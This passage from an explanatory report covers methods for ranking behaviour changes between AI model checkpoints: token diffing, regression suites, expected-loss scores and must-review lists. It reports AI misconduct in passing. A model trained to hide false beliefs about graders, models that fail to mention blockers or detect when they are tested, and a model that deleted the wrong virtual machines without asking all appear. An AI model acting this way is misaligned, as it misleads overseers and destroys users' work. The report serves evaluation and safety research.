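The methods so far start from whole replies. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability, and software can compare two versions at that level. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

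Here p is the probability that one version gives a token and q is the probability that the other gives it. Kempf and colleagues divided this number by the two versions' combined entropy, a measure of how undecided they were, so the score would favour places where the versions actively disagreed. At the highest-scoring places, they had each version continue the text 20 times.

The continuations differed mostly in formatting. One Gemini version opened equations with two dollar signs and the other with one, and one marked headings with hash signs where the other used bold type. The score probably contributes to this, because it is much higher when two versions almost always make different choices. If one version picks the first of two options 99% of the time and the other picks it 1% of the time, the score is about 40. If they pick it 70% and 30% of the time, the score is only about 0.3. Formatting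 habits are often close to all-or-nothing, while a shift towards riskier advice can be spread over many possible wordings, none of them certain.

Comparing probabilities in existing text has a similar tendency. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looked for groups of words that one model predicts better than another. It kept a group if the two models' probabilities typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than 2.7. It used the ratio as well as the gap because a rare word can have a large ratio and a tiny gap. The groups included exclamation marks after emotional statements and the word "were" in "if you were". These differences in prediction are real, but a reviewer can learn little from them about how a model would treat a user.

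Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got more informative results by looking for tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely across many unrelated texts. Their method works as follows:

1. Both versions read the opening of about 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the first 30 positions, the software compares the versions' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.
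3. It records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in the fine-tuned version.
4. It ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

The method can detect a tendency too weak to appear in replies, because neither version has to write anything. In a search for traces of training on false facts about baking, it found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on activations, even when the team had mixed in twice as much ordinary text.

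A harder test used a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, for example, matching the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. But the same list contained single digits and words such as "for", "in" and "to", and the researchers running the test already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. A reviewer who didn't know the beliefs could see that chocolate mattered and still not learn that the model might add it where it doesn't belong.

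Diff Mining's results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish replies that ordinary web text had not revealed. Diff Mining is therefore useful for finding leads to test, but its token ranking doesn't show which behaviours are most important.

### Whether anomaly scores track importance

The clearest measurements come from other fields. In *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019) tested an anomaly detector on records of how the brightness of objects in the sky changes over time. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides the data at random points. An object that is alone after only a few divisions is unusual and gets a high score. The team checked how many of the highest-scoring 2% of objects were scientifically interesting.

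| Method | Interesting objects, simulated data | Interesting objects, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 5% |
| Anomaly score | 8% | 15% |
| Anomaly score with expert feedback | 81% | 27% |

The anomaly score found interesting objects three or four times as often as random selection, but at least 85% of the objects it selected were still uninteresting. In the real data, the first interesting object ranked 20th. If the same rate held for checkpoint differences, a reviewer who read the 60 strangest would find about nine that mattered.

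Feedback made a large difference. An expert looked at the top candidate, and if it was uninteresting, the program reduced the weight of whatever had given it a high score. The 81% is probably optimistic, because the simulation used a few well-defined kinds of object and took the expert's answers from a file. *HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection* (2021) proposes a simpler correction for network faults. The method counts how often experts ignored a measurement despite its high anomaly score, perhaps because it was an effect of the fault rather than its cause, and ranks that measurement lower in future.

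Checkpoint reviewers could do the same by marking formatting changes as uninteresting until the program stopped putting them first. This would work best for common kinds of difference, because reviewers can't have given the program feedback on a kind of dangerous behaviour they have never seen.

Surprise has a similar weakness, because more surprising findings aren't necessarily more useful. Agarwal and colleagues asked people with advanced scientific training to rate their system's findings. When the system searched for findings that changed the model's beliefs, 67% surprised the raters, compared with 15% when it searched for ones the model labelled interesting. Yet the two sets scored almost the same for interest (0.73 and 0.74) and usefulness (0.79 and 0.78). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the vagueness of the two terms.

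An automated score may not match human surprise well. Ye and colleagues scored datasets by how many of three language models failed to predict each dataset's side effect. They then told machine-learning researchers what the side effects were and asked how surprised they were. On a five-point scale, average surprise was 2.7 for the side effects that the most models predicted and only 3.4 for those that the fewest predicted.

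### Testing the argument on A to F

The argument for ranking changes by size is that harm grows with the number of replies a change affects, and size measures that number. The argument for ranking them by surprise is that developers already know about the changes they intended, nobody has yet assessed the unexpected ones, and review time is best spent on what nobody has assessed.

To test both, suppose the developer trained the new checkpoint on replies that users rated highly, to make its answers shorter and better organised.

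| | Change where it can happen | New rate ÷ old rate | Extra replies per million | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tables | 11 points | 12 | 110,000 | Yes |
| B: shorter replies | A third shorter | Not a rate | Almost all replies change | Yes |
| C: pet word | 0.2 points | 3 | 2,000 | No |
| D: reckless money advice | 2.8 points | 15 | 560 | No |
| E: agreement with a false claim | 9 points | 1.6 | 4,500 | No |
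| F: help with a dangerous request | 0.01 points | Undefined | 0.1 | No |

The ranking of changes by size depends on the measure. By number of extra replies, the pet word ranks above the reckless money advice. By ratio, the money advice ranks first, but the pet word still ranks above agreement with false claims. The ratio for F is undefined because the old rate was zero. A common fix is to add half an event to each count, which gives F a ratio of 3, about the same as the pet word's. The tables rank above agreement with false claims on all three measures.

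Only the count of extra replies measures how many replies a change affects, and it ranks F last. Harm grows with that count only among changes that do similar harm per reply. An extra table does almost no harm, so 110,000 of them do less harm than one answer that helps somebody hurt people.

Ranking by surprise orders the top of the queue better, because changes A and B are intended and can move down. They still need a quick check, since an intended change can go too far. For example, replies that are a third shorter may have lost their warnings.

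A change can need assessment even if it was expected, as E shows. Users may give high ratings to replies that agree with them, so a good forecast would include E as a likely side effect. An anomaly score based on that forecast would then give E a lower priority for review, even though the developer never wanted it. Better forecasting would make this worse, because more harmful side effects would count as expected. Developers can avoid the problem by basing the anomaly score on a written list of the changes they want, and using forecasts only to add behaviours to look for.

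F could score zero on the belief-shift measure, since one reply in 10,000 shouldn't convince anyone that the rate has risen. C and D would both count as surprises because neither is related to shorter, better-organised answers. But a pet word is as unexpected as reckless advice about money, so a reviewer who ranked changes by surprise would have no reason to read the advice first.

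## Whether something that used to work now fails

A regression is a change for the worse in something that the earlier version did properly. Reckless advice about money makes the replies worse, whereas a pet word does not. Comparing two sets of replies is enough to show a difference, but calling it a regression also requires a standard of correct behaviour, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests (short checks that a program gives the right output) or a written rule about which requests to refuse.

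Three of the six differences in the running example are regressions by almost any developer's standard: the reckless money advice (D), the agreement with false claims (E) and the help with a dangerous request (F). The pet word breaks no rule. Whether tables and shorter replies count as regressions depends on the product. A table may help in a chat window but be useless in an app that reads replies aloud. Ranking by regression would put D, E and F first but wouldn't show which of them matters most.

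### Negative flips

A negative flip is a single test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The usual summary is:

negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / cases the old version got right

An update can raise average accuracy and still cause many negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave the same 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen model. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, from 41.5% to 43.6%. Their figures imply roughly these counts:

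| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Old version wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The update fixed 428 answers and broke 365, so almost 800 changes produced a net gain of only 63. The negative flip rate is 365 / 1,245, or 29.3%. Dividing by all 3,000 questions instead would give 12.2%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same type of denominator.

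Sheng and Lu studied five such updates on six benchmarks, for a total of 30 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 29 of them, but all 30 contained negative flips, at rates from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from an update to a Mistral model, tested on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved.

Some of these flips occur on questions the old version had answered correctly by luck, so they don't show a loss of ability. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the old Qwen model got 147 of 448 right, or 33%, compared with 25% for pure guessing. If it could reliably answer about 47 questions and guessed on the rest, about 100 of its correct answers were lucky. A new version that also had to guess on those 100 would miss about 75. There were 61 flips, so guessing could account for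 all of them. A negative flip is better evidence of a regression when the old version reliably answered the question correctly.

The flip rate also depends on how success is defined. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied retrievers, the programs that search a library for passages that a language model then reads. They replaced BM25, an older keyword method, with three newer retrievers. On one set of 3,452 questions, BM25 put a relevant passage in its top ten for 1,600 questions, and one of the newer retrievers, E5, did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions that BM25 had failed, but failed on 63 of the 1,600 that BM25 had got right, a flip rate of 3.9%. When only the top passage counted, the flip rate was 28.6%.

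HotpotQA, another of their question sets, contains questions that need evidence from several passages. When success required only one relevant passage in the top ten, a retriever called BGE failed on 2.2% of the questions where BM25 succeeded. The figure rose to 13.7% when success required every relevant passage to be in the top ten. Both calculations used the same search results, so the sixfold difference came entirely from the definition of success.

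Preventing negative flips can also prevent some improvements. When Irankhah and Arif combined E5's ranking with BM25's, the number of broken questions fell from 63 to 12, but the net gain fell from 1,359 questions to 997. A developer who refused every update with a regression would reject many good ones, so somebody has to decide which regressions are acceptable.

The same arithmetic applies to difference E, where agreement with false claims rose from 75 to 120 of the 500 conversations. If the old version's 75 failures are all among the new version's 120, the update broke 45 cases. If the two groups don't overlap, it broke 120 and fixed 75. A reviewer who sees only the two rates can't tell which happened, and the second would be a much larger change in behaviour.

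### What software testing contributes

Programmers look for regressions by running a fixed set of tests, called a suite, after every change. Because the tests stay the same, a new failure usually means the change broke something. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends the same approach for language models in fields such as clinical research. The tests would include factual questions with known answers, requests that the model should refuse, attempts to extract private data, and checks for bias. Zhou recommends repeating them because a provider's update can change a product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same. In a regulated field, the product might then need a new assessment.

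A large test suite can take a long time to run, so programmers start with the tests most likely to fail. They look for tests that failed in the past and tests that use the code that has just changed. Past failures are useful for language models too, since a developer can easily record which tests earlier checkpoints failed. Choosing tests by what has changed works less well for models. A program's files show which parts depend on which, but fine-tuning can change replies on any subject. The subject of the training data is therefore only a rough guide to what may break, and can help a developer decide which tests to run first but not which ones to skip.

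Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail when nothing has changed, are normal in language models. Suppose both versions pass a test 90% of the time. The chance that the old version passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so 1,000 such tests would produce about 90 negative flips by chance alone. Sheng and Lu avoided this by having each model always choose its most probable next token, which makes the results repeatable. But users usually get replies generated with some randomness, so a developer also needs to test the model with that randomness.

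With a language model, it's risky to dismiss a failed test because it passes when rerun, as software testers usually do. Suppose the old version gave a required warning 99% of the time and the new one gives it 70% of the time. After a failure, three reruns would include at least one pass 97% of the time, so testers would nearly always dismiss a thirtyfold increase in missing warnings. It's safer to run the test many times on both versions and compare the pass rates statistically.

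A test can also fail because of its grader. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, though still higher than an earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity. A reviewer therefore needs to read the failed replies as well as the score.

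OpenAI had shortened this test by removing requests that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. This makes differences between versions easier to see. But if OpenAI reuses the shortened set, the results can't show whether a later version fails on the removed requests. Those requests would be worth keeping in a separate suite, since nobody needs to read the responses until one of them fails.

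Once a test fails, software can often find the change responsible by binary search. If a test passed 64 changes ago and fails now, the software tries the version in the middle, keeps the half in which the result changed, and repeats. Six runs are enough to find the change. A developer who saves checkpoints throughout training can search them in the same way, with two complications:

- The search ends at a stretch of training rather than a line of code. To confirm which examples caused the failure, the developer has to train again without them.
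- Flaky tests can send the search the wrong way. If each run gives the right verdict 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time, so each step needs several runs.

### Predicting which answers will break

A test suite needs known right answers, which most real requests don't have. Sheng and Lu therefore tested whether signals from the models could predict negative flips. With such predictions, a developer could send the riskiest replies to a person or use the old version's replies instead. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

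Some of the signals measure how certain a single version is. The simplest is confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. The others are the gap between its top two options and how widely its attention is spread across the text.

Other signals measure how far the two versions disagree. These include the KL divergence between their probabilities and the angle between their internal activations. Another is likelihood drift, which has both versions score the answer that the new version wrote:

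likelihood drift = average log-probability under the new version − average log-probability under the old version

A high value means that the new version favours its answer much more strongly than the old version would have.

Sheng and Lu tested whether each other signal improved predictions based on the new version's confidence. Using only questions that the old version had answered correctly, they trained one simple predictor on confidence alone and another on confidence plus the signal. They compared the two on held-out questions by AUC, which here is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a random question the new version gets wrong than to a random one it still gets right. The ranges below cover the five updates.

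| Test | AUC with confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

On the MMLU-Pro exam questions in the worked case above, confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85, and the other measures of certainty rarely improved on it. Likelihood drift was more useful for code, probably because a model can write a fluent, confident program that fails its tests. It helped in four of the five updates on MBPP. The largest gain, 0.215 on HumanEval, came from an update in which confidence did worse than guessing, but HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, so its results are imprecise. Combining several of the disagreement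 signals rarely beat the best one.

Low confidence in the old answers doesn't fully explain the flips either. The old version's confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro (AUC 0.74 to 0.84) but poorly on HumanEval (AUC 0.44 to 0.64), so an update can break code that the old version wrote with confidence.

By far the strongest result came from a test on MMLU-Pro that included only questions the old version got right. A symmetric relative of KL divergence, which compares the two versions' probabilities for the answer options, reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00. Any change of answer in this test was a negative flip, so the signal only had to detect a change. When Sheng and Lu included every question, its AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because answers that go from wrong to right also produce disagreement, and a measure of difference can't by itself distinguish these improvements from regressions.

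The AUC for confidence on MMLU-Pro also fell, to between 0.59 and 0.63, without data on which questions the old version had answered correctly. In real use, nobody has this data in advance, so the lower figures are more realistic.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one update on GSM8K, choosing requests by confidence caught 40% of the negative flips, four times as many as random selection would. In an update on HumanEval, choosing by confidence caught none, while choosing by a KL signal caught 29.4% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. They chose these signals after seeing the results, so a developer would first need to find out which one works for a given update. For now, such signals can help a reviewer choose which unmarked replies to read, but tasks with right answers still need a test suite.

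### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Many behaviours that users rely on have no test because nobody has written them down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in prompts that developers write for their products. A prompt for a travel assistant, for example, may ask for a friendly tone but not for visa reminders. If the model gives the reminders anyway, the developer may come to depend on them without noticing.

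Yang and colleagues chose 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took candidates from published prompts and from a language model, and kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that each was stated equally often. Short programs and a language model checked each reply against all 20. The language model's checks agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time.

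When the prompt left out a requirement, the models still met it at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They were best at formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, and much worse at requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather.

The team then compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. Performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

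The large drops are stronger evidence than the small ones, because Yang and colleagues set aside only about 100 examples per task for testing, and a change in one or two replies could account for some of the smaller drops. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may regress at different rates. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. An update that improves instruction-following helps the model meet stated requirements, but whether it meets unstated ones depends on its habits, which further training can change.

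Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the models followed each requirement less reliably as more were added, and performance fell by as much as 19%. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the important requirements whether or not the prompt states them.

These results show why a reviewer can't dismiss every change of style. The GPT-4o change is a regression for a developer whose users skim the replies, even though a comparison tool might describe it in terms that sound trivial, such as "uses fewer headings and lists". The developer can settle many such cases in advance by listing what the product depends on and having software check each reported difference against the list.

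### A regression among steady results

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but they regressed on two tests, where they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

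An average over all the tests could have hidden this regression, because improvements elsewhere would have offset it. Running the same tests on each new model and reporting each result separately makes it visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for the previous month's models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both have a section called "Blocker Deception", which is presumably one of the two tests. Users would also find the regression hard to notice, because someone told that a job is finished has little reason to check for a missing file.

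OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. In Yang and colleagues' terms, these instructions turn an unstated requirement into a stated one. They help Codex users, but a company building its own product on the same model would have to write similar instructions itself.

Steady scores can also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests could keep its scores while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder, so he takes scores similar to the previous model's as a sign that alignment work is falling behind. The same summary reports regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's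 refusals. After finding these regressions, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### What a suite can't find

The main objection to regression suites is that they find only failures somebody thought to test for. Yang and colleagues point out that the requirements people overlook are often important. A travel assistant may suggest a dangerous activity so rarely that a developer who tries a few prompts never sees it. Other requirements, such as suggesting places that are close together, are hard to check by reading a reply.

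The standard reply is that a developer can add each newly discovered failure to the suite. OpenAI did this after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in released products, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

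A test based on one incident is a good defence against the same failure happening again, but it comes too late to prevent the first incident. A perfect score on the test is weaker evidence about related failures, especially if the developer has trained the model on similar cases.

Checkpoint comparison can supply some of the missing tests before release. If a reviewer reads D and confirms that the money advice is reckless, the developer can save the questions that produced it and run them on every later checkpoint. The test suite would then check for that failure automatically, leaving reviewers more time for differences that no test covers. F is harder to handle this way because running its dangerous request once on each checkpoint would almost never catch a model that complies once in 10,000 trials.

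## How much harm a change could do

A test suite can show that several behaviour changes are failures, but not which one a reviewer should read first. One way to decide is to estimate how much harm each could do, based on its severity and exposure. Severity is how bad one occurrence of the behaviour would be. It depends partly on reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards and how difficult that would be. Exposure is how often users meet the situation in which the behaviour can occur.

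Developers can usually go back to the previous checkpoint within a day or so, which makes it easy to overlook whether the harm itself can be reversed. Going back doesn't restore money a user has lost or work a model has deleted. In one case OpenAI found while simulating internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three remote virtual machines but couldn't find them. It picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. A count of deletions would be the same for this as for the clean-up the user had asked for.

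### The expected-loss score

The simplest way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

expected loss = exposure × change in frequency × harm per case

Harm per case needs a unit. In the running example, let one case of agreeing with a false claim count as 1, and suppose the developer decides that reckless money advice is 10 times as bad and help with a dangerous request 10,000 times as bad. Per million conversations, the scores are:

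| | Conversations where it can happen | Change in frequency | Extra cases | Harm per case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: reckless money advice | 20,000 | 2.8 points | 560 | 10 | 5,600 |
| E: agreement with a false claim | 50,000 | 9 points | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| F: help with a dangerous request | 1,000 | 0.01 points | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

This is already better than ranking by size, which put the tables first. It also shows that F isn't negligible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, F would cause about 50 extra cases a week.

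A developer can estimate the first two factors from data. Usage records show how often people ask about money, and tests show how often the model answers badly. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses past traffic to forecast how a new model will behave in real use. OpenAI tested the method by committing in advance to forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

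Nobody can measure the third factor in the same way, and the ranking depends heavily on it. D ranks above E only if the developer considers D at least eight times as bad. F ranks above E if its weight exceeds 45,000, and first if it exceeds 56,000. A reasonable person could choose 10,000 or 100,000, because "a dangerous request" covers both breaking into a neighbour's wifi and spreading a disease. The average harm depends almost entirely on the worst requests, which are the hardest to estimate. If one dangerous request in 1,000 could lead to a disaster with a weight of 100 million, those requests alone would raise F's average weight to 100,000.

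F's frequency is uncertain too, because it is based on one occurrence in 10,000 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Over that range, the weight at which F ranks first varies from about 10,000 to about 2 million.

Under this formula, any harm, even one with a tiny weight, can outweigh any other if it is common enough. If an unwanted table counts as a hundredth of a false agreement, A's 110,000 extra tables score 1,100, which ranks A above F.

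### Objections to multiplied scores

Many organisations avoid numerical weights by using a risk matrix, a table with ratings of frequency along one side, ratings of severity along the other, and a priority in each cell. A risk with "low" frequency and "high" severity might get "medium" priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that this can lead to worse decisions. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

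Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is "high". The matrix gives low priority to a risk that is low on both and medium priority to a risk that is high on one. A risk with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 but gets low priority, while one with frequency 0.1 and severity 0.65 has an expected loss of only 0.065 but gets medium priority. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, as in these examples, every medium-priority risk has a smaller expected loss than every low-priority one, so assigning the priorities by coin toss would do better than using the matrix.

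Checkpoint differences probably have this pattern, because developers test hardest for serious failures and fix the common ones, so the serious failures that remain tend to be rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) takes up Cox's point but still considers a matrix useful for prompting discussion about which risks are high and which are low.

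The expected-loss score avoids the errors that come from sorting numbers into bands. It doesn't avoid another of Cox's objections, which is that rating severity takes subjective judgement, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing categories with ranges and probability distributions, so that the uncertainty stays visible. If D's weight could be anywhere from 5 to 20, E's from 0.5 to 2 and F's from 1,000 to a million, the scores become:

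- D: 2,800 to 11,200
- E: 2,250 to 9,000
- F: 100 to 100,000

Any order of the three is now possible. This is fairer than a single ranking and is a good reason to read all three if there is time, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can read only one.

Software security has more experience with such scores than AI does, because companies discover more weaknesses in their programs than they can fix. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 weaknesses in Microsoft products. Only five ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. The systems measure different things, such as how much damage an attack would do or how likely one is in the next 30 days, so Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging the scores may add confusion.

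Attackers were known to have used 13 of the 600 weaknesses. CVSS, the standard severity score, gave 12 of those 13 at least 7 out of 10, but it also scored more than half of all 600 that high, so it caught most of the dangerous ones partly by flagging so many. EPSS, which forecasts attacks, gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10%.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compares two successive versions of CVSS on the same 113 weaknesses. The scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. The paper also proposes multiplying severity, urgency and the probability of an attack into a single score. It presents this formula as a rule of thumb, because the formula is untested and real risks may not combine by multiplication.

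### Events that always get attention

Medicine regulators partly solve this problem without using weights. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects too many reports of suspected side effects for staff to study each one, so software looks for events that are reported unusually often with a particular medicine. If liver failure makes up 2% of reports about one medicine and 0.5% of reports about all others, the ratio between them is 4. Staff investigate when a cautious estimate of the ratio is high enough and there are enough reports.

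Rare events can fail this test for the same reason F fails a significance test. Between 2003 and 2007, regulators added 405 serious reactions to the official descriptions of 191 products. Statistical screening detected 217 of them earlier than other methods, but missed 109 altogether.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of designated medical events, which had 62 entries in early 2023. EMA's *Signal management* describes these as conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Staff give reports of them special attention whatever the statistics show. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that some conditions usually result from a medicine, so a medicine is the likely cause even when there is only one report.

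Severity alone doesn't justify a place on such a list. The guideline warns that prioritising every report of a death could produce many false alarms, presumably because patients also die of the illnesses they were taking the medicine for. The list leaves out conditions common in the general population, and EMA says it isn't meant to be complete. The guideline recommends reviewing the list periodically in the light of experience.

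There is little direct evidence that the list speeds up warnings. Of about 4,500 warnings about side effects published from 1986 to 2020, those about listed events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events. Both groups typically came nine or ten years after the first report. Many of these warnings are older than the 2017 guideline, and nobody knows how long they would have taken without a list, so the figures don't prove that the list fails. However, warnings based on well-documented reports typically came within two or three years. If the same is true of AI reviewers, a must-review list will work better when each entry in the queue includes the full conversations behind it.

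The argument for a list is in one way stronger for AI models than for medicines, because a dangerous reply in a test certainly came from the model, while a patient's liver failure may have nothing to do with the medicine. But doctors have decades of experience of which conditions medicines cause, and AI developers have only a few years' experience of what training does.

### Questions in place of scores

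A decision tree also avoids multiplying. An analyst answers a few questions about each item, and the combination of answers determines the action. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) designed such a tree for software weaknesses, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). They argue that people need a decision, and that a number such as 8.9 can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

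CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses a version with four questions:

1. Have attackers used this weakness, or has anyone published a way to use it?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would an attack give partial or total control of the program?
4. Would the harm to essential services and to people's well-being be low, medium or high?

The outcomes are "track", "track*", "attend" and "act", which range from fixing the problem on the normal schedule to fixing it as soon as possible. Suppose attackers are using a weakness that gives them total control, but they can't automate the attack. The outcome is "track" if the harm is low, "attend" if it's medium and "act" if it's high.

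CISA's fourth question rates harm to people as minimal, material or irreversible. Irreversible harm, which includes several likely deaths or the collapse of a financial system, makes the answer "high" however unimportant the affected program is to an organisation's work. Multiplying the factors into a score would let a low value for one cancel a high value for another.

The tree still depends on judgements about harm. In a pilot of an early version, six analysts rated nine weaknesses. Spring and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for whether attackers had used the weakness but only 0.12 for the effect on safety. The safety question had more possible answers, which tends to lower kappa. But five of the six analysts had written the system, so outsiders might have agreed even less. Spring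 and colleagues later revised the definitions but didn't repeat the test.

Koscinski and colleagues found that the harm question can decide the outcome. They ran the tree three times on their 13 weaknesses with known attacks, changing only the answer to that question. None of the 13 reached the top category when the answer was "low", eight did when it was "medium", and all 13 did when it was "high". Answering "high" also produced so many ties that a request for the top 20 weaknesses returned 279. In Hellsten and colleagues' data from a model of a power network, by contrast, 621 of 659 entries received the lowest outcome and only two received the highest, which gives an analyst a short list to start with but no order for the 621.

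A developer could use a simple tree for checkpoint differences:

1. Could a single case cause serious harm that nobody can undo? If so, a person reads the difference first.
2. If not, does the behaviour mislead users or break a written rule? If so, a person reads it next.
3. Otherwise, it waits until there is time.

F would come first without anyone having to choose between a weight of 10,000 and one of 100,000. E would be next, and A, B and C would wait. Reviewers might disagree about D, because losing one's savings can be close to irreversible. That disagreement would affect only D's place in the queue, whereas a disagreement about weights could change the order of the whole queue.

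### What belongs on a must-review list

A must-review list for AI would contain the kinds of behaviour that a person always reviews, regardless of their statistics. EMA's criteria suggest choosing behaviours that are serious even when they happen once, that training is known to cause, and that are rare enough to keep the list short. At least four kinds of behaviour meet these criteria.

Deception belongs on the list because a model that hides what it has done makes its own reports unreliable, along with any tests that depend on them. The failure of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to mention obstacles is a mild example. An expected-loss score for a single omission would not include this damage to other evidence.

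Weakened refusals include F and less obvious changes. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but regressed slightly in two. It was easier to mislead by writing the beginning of its reply or by putting harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. Both regressions matter mainly when somebody is trying to misuse the model, so they would have little effect on ordinary use.

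A model resists correction when it avoids shutdown, evades monitoring or works around limits on what it may do. Developers need to be able to correct a model to fix any of its other faults, so even a small increase in resistance can make later mistakes harder to reverse.

The fourth kind is harm to vulnerable users, such as children or people thinking about suicide. They take part in a small share of conversations, so harm to them barely changes an average over all traffic. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these regressions by changing the system prompt of its chat product.

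OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable replies in 68% of difficult conversations about mental health, and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 92%. On hateful content, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 80%, down from its predecessor's 90%. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail with ordinary users.

Some 2026 system cards also sort failures by severity. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. Counting only the serious flags keeps a large number of trivial ones from hiding them and avoids numerical weights, but someone still has to define the severity levels. Half as many flags could also mean more harm if the remaining cases are worse, so it makes sense to read the flagged cases as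 well as count them.

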